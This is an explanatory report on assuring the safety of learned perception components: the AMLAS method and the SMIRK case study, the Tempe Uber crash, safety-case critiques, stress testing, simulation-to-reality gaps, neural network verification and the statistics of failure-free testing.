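In the third stage, developers must say what would make their data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and then check the data against those requirements. For the warehouse cart, relevance might mean pictures taken from the height of the cart's camera, and completeness might mean including people who kneel, carry boxes or wear vests. The labels must also be accurate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of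 majority vote. Their example of poor balance is a kidney-failure model for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

In the fourth stage, the developers train the model and test it themselves. In the fifth, they verify it on data that had no influence on training. In the sixth, they put the model into the complete system and test whether the system still meets its original safety requirements.

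This order prevents the common mistake of training a model first and then writing a requirement that it happens to meet. It also produces a lot of documentation. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents, datasets and other items, and Borg and colleagues concluded that even their tiny operating domain led to a large safety case.

### SMIRK's requirements and results

Borg and colleagues spent two years on the project that produced SMIRK and its safety case, and believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS without the involvement of any of its inventors. Besides setting limits on misses and false alarms, they require the detector to locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, process at least ten images a second, and recognise people of any size in any upright pose. The requirements don't cover people sitting or lying on the road.

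The numerical requirements are less well justified. One is that the detector identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, a figure taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was feasible and that the complete system worked in simulation, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable number of collisions, which is how the cart's limit was derived above. A detector that misses 7% of the people it meets would be far from adequate for most machines, so the figure is defensible only if the other frames, the driver or some other safeguard compensate for those misses.

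The team also had to define "false alarm" carefully. They counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the model's box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. A box around only part of a child therefore counted as a false alarm, although braking for that child would be right. Roughly half of the 330 false alarms within 80 metres on the verification images were like this. The others were pyramids, which the filter removed.

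The filter created a more serious problem because two of SMIRK's requirements conflict. The component must reject input that doesn't resemble the training data, but it must also recognise pedestrians whatever they look like.

Borg and colleagues' results show which human figures this affected. Each of the three figures in the verification set appears in about 69,000 images. The table gives the number of images, across all distances, in which the system missed each figure.

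| Figure | Missed without the filter | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. Nobody in the training images was dressed for construction work, so the filter presumably treated his outfit as unfamiliar.

The team called children the most troublesome group and checked them separately. With the filter on, the system missed a child in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres, because nearly all the misses happened further away. The same check gives a much higher miss rate for the construction worker. Subtracting the other two figures' misses from the total leaves at least 2,591 for him within 50 metres, in roughly 30,700 images. That is about 8.4%, above the 7% limit that the system as a whole comfortably met.

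Another result depends on which version of a requirement one uses. The requirements allow the system to miss a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive frames in at most 1% of sequences, but in the results, Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3%. The measured share with the filter on was 2.3%, so the system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the two limits may be a typing error.

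The tests of the complete system didn't reveal either problem. The team chose its 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. Only four included the construction worker, so they could easily miss a weakness that affects one image in twelve. Once the filter has rejected an object, it also keeps rejecting it whatever later frames show, so a single wrong rejection of a pedestrian can stop SMIRK from braking at all.

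Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every plain shape a single, simpler one, and they say more realistic radar might have changed the results of the system tests. They switched the filter off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there. The simulated world contains almost nothing except what the team put in it, so tests there provide little evidence of how often SMIRK would mistake a postbox or a dog for a person. Anyone can find these weaknesses because the team published its data, requirements and results, which very few makers of safety systems do.

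### The requirement missing in Tempe

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are right. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption in the argument and leave its justification to the wider safety case. One of their example requirements is that a car 50 metres from a crossing identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing. A detector could meet this requirement perfectly and still miss somebody who crosses the road elsewhere.

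On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The system had time to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and didn't predict her path correctly until it was too late.

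According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system predicted an object's path partly from its class. For example, it might predict that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, but it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. Its classification of Herzberg switched between vehicle, "other" and bicycle.

Each time the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Someone walking steadily across the road could therefore look like a series of new objects, each with either no direction or the wrong one. The system detected that she was moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The developers had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to prevent needless braking, and the delay used up most of the remaining time.

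A more accurate classifier might have saved her, but the system also lacked an easily stated requirement to keep tracking anything moving towards the car's path, whatever its class or location. Testing the classifier on labelled pictures would not have exposed this, because the fault lay in how the rest of the software used the changing labels.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly. Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, without good grounds for thinking that she would.

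UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, first published in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case for the complete vehicle, including its learned components, maintenance and interaction with people on the road, and an independent assessor to examine it. The standard contains long lists of hazards, conditions and common mistakes. Developers must address the required items or explain why they don't apply, and after release they must keep measuring whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

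UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a number of test miles. The developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and has to defend it. This makes the standard usable for many kinds of vehicle, but developers who conform to it may claim very different levels of safety. The lists help with omissions like the one in Tempe, since a developer who has to say how the vehicle handles people in unexpected places can't overlook the question, though the answer may still be poor.

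### Looking for support instead of faults

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases worked.

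In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about a year and a half before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The safety case should have been the best chance to find the fault before it killed anybody. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people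 writing them would think about what could go wrong.

The SMIRK safety case shows a milder form of the same problem. It was prepared more carefully than the Nimrod safety case, but it checked one group that looked troublesome, found that the group passed, and declared that the system met all its requirements, although the same table included the figures for the construction worker.

The main reply to Leveson is to make the search for faults part of the safety case. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, does this with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible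 confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

Assurance 2.0 also limits arguments to five kinds of step, so that a reviewer can see what each step is supposed to do. In the warehouse example, a "concretion" step turns "the cart is acceptably safe" into "at most one dangerous failure in a million hours". A "calculation" step divides that figure by the rate of encounters. The other three kinds split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent one or connect it to evidence.

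Reviewers can challenge each step. The team may have counted encounters in a quiet month. The test pictures may show only people standing up. The laser scanner may miss people in the same places as the detector, such as behind a stack of pallets. A developer could answer the first doubt with a longer count and the second with new pictures. But if the scanner and detector do miss people in the same places, the argument for the looser limit of 500 in a million fails, and the detector has to meet a much stricter one.

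Defeaters are an improvement because they record who raised a doubt and how the team dealt with it, but they don't remove confirmation bias. If the people who wrote the claims also write the defeaters, they can choose weak ones that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the remaining problems of Assurance 2.0. It would help to have someone outside the project write the defeaters, preferably someone who gets credit for finding a fault.

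### Newer methods and how far anyone has tested them

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is meant to make safety cases more complete and easier to reuse. Chen and colleagues divide the development of a self-driving vehicle into requirements, testing and the period after release. For each, they use six headings borrowed from factory quality control (people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment) to prompt for claims, evidence and defeaters. They present this as a way to identify a complete set of safety arguments. That claim is too strong, because a team prompted by "environment" to think about pedestrians could still overlook the fact that people cross roads in the wrong place.

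*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York, 2025) describes safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects these concerns to the technical evidence, and a grounded one follows established safety practice. AMLAS supplies the part about learned components. For the warehouse cart, the wider argument would cover who bears the remaining risk and whether the staff in the aisles had any say in it, but it wouldn't make the miss rate easier to establish.

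*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, designed mainly for systems whose abilities developers often discover only after training, such as those based on large language models. One template handles claims that a new system adds little risk compared with an existing one. This is useful where nobody knows the right answer for each case, but any fault in the comparison carries over to the claim. If the existing system is dangerous, for example, the new one can satisfy the claim and still be dangerous. Other researchers have written patterns for particular technologies. For example, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers driving models that take instructions in ordinary language.

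These methods have had some practical use. Paterson and colleagues report that developers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and that it has informed guidance for industry and government. Lee and colleagues try their templates on a government system for evaluating tenders, a real application but one without moving machinery. Yu and colleagues build their example for a driving model that runs in a simulator.

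Such examples show that people can use a method to produce a safety case, but not that the resulting case is more likely to be right. To test this, researchers could plant known faults in several safety cases, give them to experienced assessors with and without the new method, and count how many faults each group finds. SMIRK would suit such a test because it already contains faults and all its evidence is public.

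Real commercial reviews would be better still, but they are hard to get. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the information about who contributed what, even though SMIRK exists only in a simulator.

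## Stress tests, simulation and mathematical proof before release

The detector in the illustrative warehouse cart may miss at most five in a million hazardous encounters, and its held-out score can't show whether it meets that limit. Before release, the developers can gather more evidence by testing the detector under conditions they choose, running the cart in simulation, or proving properties of the model mathematically.

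### Subgroups, shifts and matched pairs

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test: stratified, shifted and contrastive.

A stratified test splits the ordinary test data by some feature and scores each group separately. The cart's developers could compare miss rates for people who stand, kneel or carry boxes, which would require extra labels but no new pictures. Scoring SMIRK separately on each human figure exposes its problem with the construction worker. Small groups give imprecise estimates, however. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 held-out pictures show somebody kneeling and the detector misses two of them. The measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, so the developers need more pictures of people kneeling to estimate it precisely.

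A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The developers could darken their existing pictures on a computer, or drive the cart around at night with half the lights off. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small road-sign classifier recognised 96.5% of German signs, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, although the foreign tests included only types of sign that also occur in the German collection. Darkening pictures is much less work than collecting new ones, but a claim about how the cart performs at night would depend on how closely the darkened pictures resemble what the camera records at night.

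A contrastive test compares matched examples. The developers could photograph the same person at the same spot with and without a reflective vest, and count the pairs in which the detector finds the person in only one of the two photos. This can reveal effects that don't show up in averages. Suppose that in 500 such pairs the detector misses 25 people with the vest and 25 without it. Both miss rates are 5%, but if the detector misses different people each time, the vest changed the result in 50 pairs, and in 25 of those the detector missed the person only when they wore the vest. Matched pairs can also work without labels. If the developers brighten a frame slightly and the detector changes its answer, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

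Passing a stress test supports a claim about the tested condition, but it is no help with a condition that nobody thought of.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm caused by a vehicle that is working as designed but whose design can't handle the situation, such as when a detector misses kneeling people because its training data contained none. It doesn't cover faults such as a broken camera cable.

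The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table applies this classification to the example cart. Any scenario we can list is already known to us, so the second row contains scenarios that the cart's team might have overlooked.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person walks down a lit aisle, and the cart stops | A person wears a reflective vest, and the detector often misses them |
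| Unknown | A visitor arrives in a mascot costume, and the detector finds them anyway | A person crouches behind a sheet of clear packing film, and the detector misses them |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the design or excluding it from the operating domain. Stress tests help mainly with these known scenarios. Developers first have to find the unknown ones, through long trials, randomised simulation or reports of accidents elsewhere.

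Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that rare situations dominate the risk that remains after developers have met and fixed the common problems. These situations may form what statisticians call a heavy tail, a huge number of situations that together happen fairly often, although each is so rare that a test fleet will probably never meet it.

Suppose that once every 1,000 hours on average, carts in each of two warehouses run into a problem their detector can't handle. In the first warehouse there are only 10 kinds of problem, each occurring about once in 10,000 hours. In the second there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring about once in 10 million hours. Both teams fix every problem perfectly the first time they see it. After 50,000 hours the first team has very probably seen all ten, and a new one is likely to appear only about once in 150,000 hours. The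 second team has fixed about 50 kinds, but about 9,950 remain, so it still meets a new one about once in 1,000 hours and its carts are barely safer than before.

A developer can't tell from Koopman's argument which of these warehouses they are in. A warehouse with trained staff probably has a shorter tail than a city street, but that is a guess, and the log of past events can provide better evidence.

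### Estimating how much is still unseen

The mathematician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 for estimating how often new kinds of event will appear, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the illustrative carts log 10,000 hazardous encounters and the staff sort them into kinds. If 120 of the events are of kinds that occur only once in the log, the Good–Turing estimate is

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

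To see why this works, pick one event from the log at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new to the staff exactly when no other event in the log is of the same kind, which is true of 120 events in 10,000. The algebra gives the same result. If kind *i* has probability pᵢ, the chance that event number n + 1 is of a new kind is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

and the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once among n + 1 events is n + 1 times this sum.

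So about 12 of the next 1,000 encounters will be of kinds that nobody has logged before. Some of them may be harmless variations, but they put a heavy demand on the detector. Even if it never misses a person in a familiar kind of encounter, its miss rate *q* in new kinds must satisfy

0.012 × q ≤ 0.000005

q ≤ 0.0004

That is about one miss in 2,400 new encounters. The developers can't test this directly, because they don't know what the new encounters will be. They would need a second safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising people, or a much longer log.

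The estimate also depends on how the staff sort the events. They will count fewer one-off kinds if they group all kneeling people together than if they separate kneeling beside a pallet from kneeling behind one. A team could use broad groups to get a low figure, so someone should define the groups before looking at the log. The calculation also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, and a new rule about vests would break that assumption.

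### When simulated results count as evidence

In simulation, developers can put a thousand kneeling people in front of a cart without endangering anybody. But the simulated people, light and brakes all differ from the real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls such differences the simulation-to-reality gap and says they can affect both the result of a single test and the judgement that enough testing has been done.

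How much the gap between simulation and reality matters depends on the claim. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is a study of how several companies test automated driving. The participants thought a simulator could be good enough for planning and control but unsuitable for perception. A simulator with accurate braking distances can show whether the illustrative cart stops in time after the detector reports a person. Whether the detector reports a real person depends on fabric, lighting and camera noise, which are much harder to reproduce.

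The best way to check a simulator is to run the same tests in simulation and on the real cart, then compare the results. The comparison should concentrate on failures, because overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose the team runs 200 matched tests. The real cart fails 20 of them, and the simulated cart fails 12 of those 20 and two others. The results agree in 190 tests, or 95%, but the simulator misses 40% of the real failures.

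Even good agreement between simulated and real tests supports relying on the simulator only in conditions similar to those the team compared. If the matched tests all took place by day, they do not justify trusting simulated results for the night shift. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* also warns that some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, so the team should repeat each test several times.

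The simulated cart also has to run the same model as the real one. Companies often shrink a model to fit a vehicle's computer, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). According to *In the Driver's Seat*, practitioners then repeat the simulation tests. They are right to, because the smaller model can make different mistakes.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco measured the gap between simulation and reality using a small self-driving car on indoor tracks. The car had a camera and a depth sensor, and they built a digital copy of it and its surroundings. They ran hundreds of tests in four set-ups with matching road layouts and obstacles. The first was entirely simulated. In the second, the real car drove around an empty track while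 its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The fourth was entirely real.

Pure simulation underestimated how much real driving varies, because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Putting a real car on the track made the movement more realistic, but the sensor data was still artificial. Mixed reality came closest to real driving and was the only method to reproduce the real system's failures. Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved.

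These results come from a model car that avoided static obstacles in two rooms, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for a full-size vehicle with a better simulator. But a small room that researchers can measure and photograph in detail should be one of the easier places to simulate, and failures still didn't transfer reliably.

In mixed-reality tests of the warehouse cart, the background in each picture would be real, but the person the detector has to recognise would be computer-generated. The tests would therefore be good evidence about braking and steering in a real aisle, but weaker evidence that the detector finds real people.

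### How a verifier proves something about a network

Tests and simulations check one input at a time. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range. It searches for a counterexample and proves the statement if it can show that none exists.

A tiny invented network shows how this works. It looks at a picture with two pixels, whose brightness values are x₁ and x₂, and reports a person if the score *s* is above zero:

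h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = 0.15 + h₁ − h₂

In the original picture both pixels are 0.5, so s = 0.25 and the network reports a person. The developers want to prove that this answer stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 0.1, to anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

A verifier usually starts by quickly calculating ranges. Here h₁ is between 0 and 0.3 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.2, so *s* can't be lower than 0.15 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.05. This bound is below zero, so it doesn't settle the question. It is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which no single picture produces together.

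The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and *s* is at least 0.15.
- If x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.9, then s = 0.15 − (x₁ − x₂). Since x₂ is at least 0.4, x₁ is at most 0.5, the difference is at most 0.1, and *s* is at least 0.05.
- If x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0.9, then s = 2x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05.

The cases cover every possibility, so no allowed change can make the component miss the person. A million random tests could have provided evidence for this, but not proof.

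The "max" steps, which engineers call ReLUs, cause the difficulty. Each ReLU can be on or off, and each combination of these states is a separate case. Within a case, the network consists of straight-line formulas, which computers handle easily. But *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

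*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of this splitting. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it runs. It splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary, and often it isn't.

The researchers tried Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and five outputs for the possible advisories. The networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. One property to be proved is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

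### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe compared 13 verifiers in July 2026. It still includes the ACAS Xu networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per property. The best tools combine range calculations with case splitting, as in the two-pixel example, and run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the others.

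The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its size overstates the achievement, because the allowed changes to the input are small. Some of the problems for this network change only a single pixel.

Certified accuracy is a better measure of progress. It is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The table gives results for image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs easier. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200. Brightness runs from 0 to 255. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per picture.

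| Pictures and model | Allowed change in each brightness value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

With an allowed change of 2, the wide model is more accurate, but the verifier certified fewer pictures for it, partly because it ran out of time more often. Developers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a model that performs worse on ordinary pictures. All these figures are very far from five errors in a million.

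The competition also includes a simplified object detector, which is closer to what the warehouse cart needs. It takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, and its makers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The property requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after the picture is changed.

Verifiers contain bugs too. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs of such claims that other programs can confirm. Until then, a safety case should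 use at least two independently written verifiers.

Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round at every step. Two computers may round differently, so an input very close to the boundary can count as a person on one and not on the other. The proof should therefore leave a margin for rounding error and cover the shrunken model in the cart, not a more precise version in the laboratory.

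### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The main limit on proof is that even a perfect, instant verifier needs a precise statement of what must be true. For ACAS Xu, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching". The input to a person detector is a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those grids that show a person. If somebody could, the cart could use the formula instead of a learned detector.

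Researchers mostly prove something weaker, that the model's answer doesn't change when a labelled picture changes slightly. This is useful against small disturbances such as sensor noise. But pictures of the same person kneeling and standing differ greatly pixel by pixel, so a proof about one doesn't cover the other, or a picture of a new person walking into the aisle.

Even a small movement of the camera changes many pixels. One set of problems in the competition covers indoor camera movements of, for example, about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. At full speed, the illustrative cart moves 0.01 mm in about seven millionths of a second.

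Some researchers get around the missing definition by attaching a learned image generator to the network. One competition problem uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations into a picture, which the controller takes as input. The combined network has only four inputs, all with a limited range, so the verifier can prove statements about every picture the generator produces within that range. But these proofs cover only generated pictures, so the developers still face the simulation-to-reality gap and have to show that real pictures are similar enough.

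Proof is more useful for small learned parts with meaningful inputs. Suppose the example cart had a learned speed controller whose inputs were the cart's current speed and the distance to the nearest person. A verifier could probably show that the controller never commands more than 0.3 metres per second when the distance input is below one metre. This would be strong evidence for one step of the safety case, but it would not show that the cart is safe around a person the detector has missed.

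### Does Rice's theorem make safe AI impossible to prove?

In October 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine) reported that mathematics makes it impossible to guarantee that AI will behave safely. A second outlet ran the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is mathematically proven"). Both refer to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. Henry Gordon Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953, so the study may be his paper.

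RBC-Ukraine first argues that there are too many combinations to check. A computer would need 77 years to try every route through 20 cities, and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30 cities. The article then says that six safety settings with ten options each give a million combinations. But its figures for the routes imply a speed of about a billion combinations a second, and at that speed a computer would check all million in a thousandth of a second.

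Real systems have far more combinations, but a proof doesn't have to try them one by one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003 and proved in 2004 that no shorter one exists. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. Three months after finding the route, they had shown that any better one could save at most 69 units out of 855,597. Verifiers use the same idea when they calculate limits for a whole range of inputs at once.

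The second argument is based on Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The article concludes that nobody can guarantee safe behaviour in every situation, and that scientists have therefore given up on proving safety and rely on limited tests.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about a particular program. It applies to ordinary software as much as to AI, yet in 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. Scientists also still pursue proofs about neural networks, such as the 1,982 by α,β-CROWN.

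A typical image detector performs a fixed number of calculations on a picture and then stops. There are finitely many possible pictures, so trying them all would in principle answer any precise question about its output. But the number of pictures is enormous, and even the best methods can take impossibly long on some networks. The relevant obstacle is therefore time rather than the theorem.

OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* makes a more careful version of the claim, that a "universal safety checker" is impossible. This is true if the checker must answer correctly for every possible program. That limit would matter to a company that wanted to certify software agents that write and run their own code, because any sound checker would sometimes have to answer "don't know" or reject a safe program.

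In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets such a requirement, but point out that developers can build in a guarantee from the start by combining operations already proved to meet it. For a machine near people, this favours small parts whose requirements can be written down, but the detector still lacks a definition of a person.

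## How much failure-free operation would show that a system is safe

Stress tests, simulation and proof can't show that the illustrative warehouse cart's detector misses at most five people in a million hazardous encounters. The most direct way to find out is to run the cart and count the misses. Elementary statistics is enough to calculate how many encounters this would take.

### The zero-failure formula

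Suppose the detector misses a person with probability *R* in each encounter, and that encounters are independent. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss is

(1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Rn)

To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R*, the team needs a run so long that a detector with rate *R* would survive it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

e^(−Rn) ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / R

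For 95% confidence, the amount of failure-free operation needed is about 3/*R*, because −ln(0.05) is nearly 3. The same formula works for hours or miles if *R* is the failure rate per hour or per mile.

| Claim | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free operation needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| The cart's detector is good enough alone | 5 per million encounters | 600,000 encounters |
| The cart's detector is good enough with a laser scanner behind it | 500 per million encounters | 6,000 encounters |
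| Driverless cars are no deadlier than average American driving | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Critical aircraft software is reliable enough | 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

At 0.2 hazardous encounters an hour, 600,000 encounters take 3 million hours of operation. Twenty carts that each run for 5,000 hours a year would need 30 years to reach that total.

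The number of failure-free encounters the cart needs depends heavily on the confidence level. It needs about 139,000 at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for vehicle components, and about 920,000 at 99%. At 50% confidence, a detector exactly at the limit would pass the test half the time.

A good detector can also fail the test. If a detector misses one person in a million, which is one-fifth of the limit, it has about a 45% chance of missing at least one person in 600,000 encounters. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 950,000 encounters.

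The team could test faster by staging encounters in a test hall. At one a minute, day and night, 600,000 encounters would take about 14 months. But the formula assumes that the test encounters have the same mix as the real ones, and staged encounters include only situations that someone thought to stage. The formula also assumes that the detector stays the same throughout. If the team retrains the detector after a miss, strictly the count starts again from zero, because the detector has changed.

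### The same limit in ordinary software

Engineers encountered this problem long before they used neural networks in vehicles. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) described it for conventional programs, such as flight control software, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They published a longer version in 1993 as *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

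Software can be given a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A program either handles a particular input correctly or it doesn't, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and the program fails whenever one of them reaches a fault. The same is true of a trained detector.

Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

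Engineers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults very rarely cause failures. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

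Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose we start with no idea of a system's failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

t / (t + s)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. To have the same chance for the next billion hours, we would need a billion failure-free hours first, unless we had very strong reasons to trust the system before it ran. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that good engineering practice and combining different kinds of evidence help, but not enough to validate the most demanding requirements.

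None of this depends on machine learning. Rejecting a learned component because nobody has tested it for 3 billion hours would mean rejecting the software in airliners too. But an assessor can also check ordinary code against its written requirements, which isn't possible for a person detector's parameters.

### Why a second version doesn't rescue the calculation

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, three teams could write separate versions and the system could use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, so a few million tests of each version seem to be enough.

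The failure probability of a system that uses several versions of a program depends heavily on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli worked through the case of a three-version program that runs once a second for an hour. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

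John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This can happen when people who work separately find the same part of a problem difficult.

A long test may not reveal that versions of a system fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

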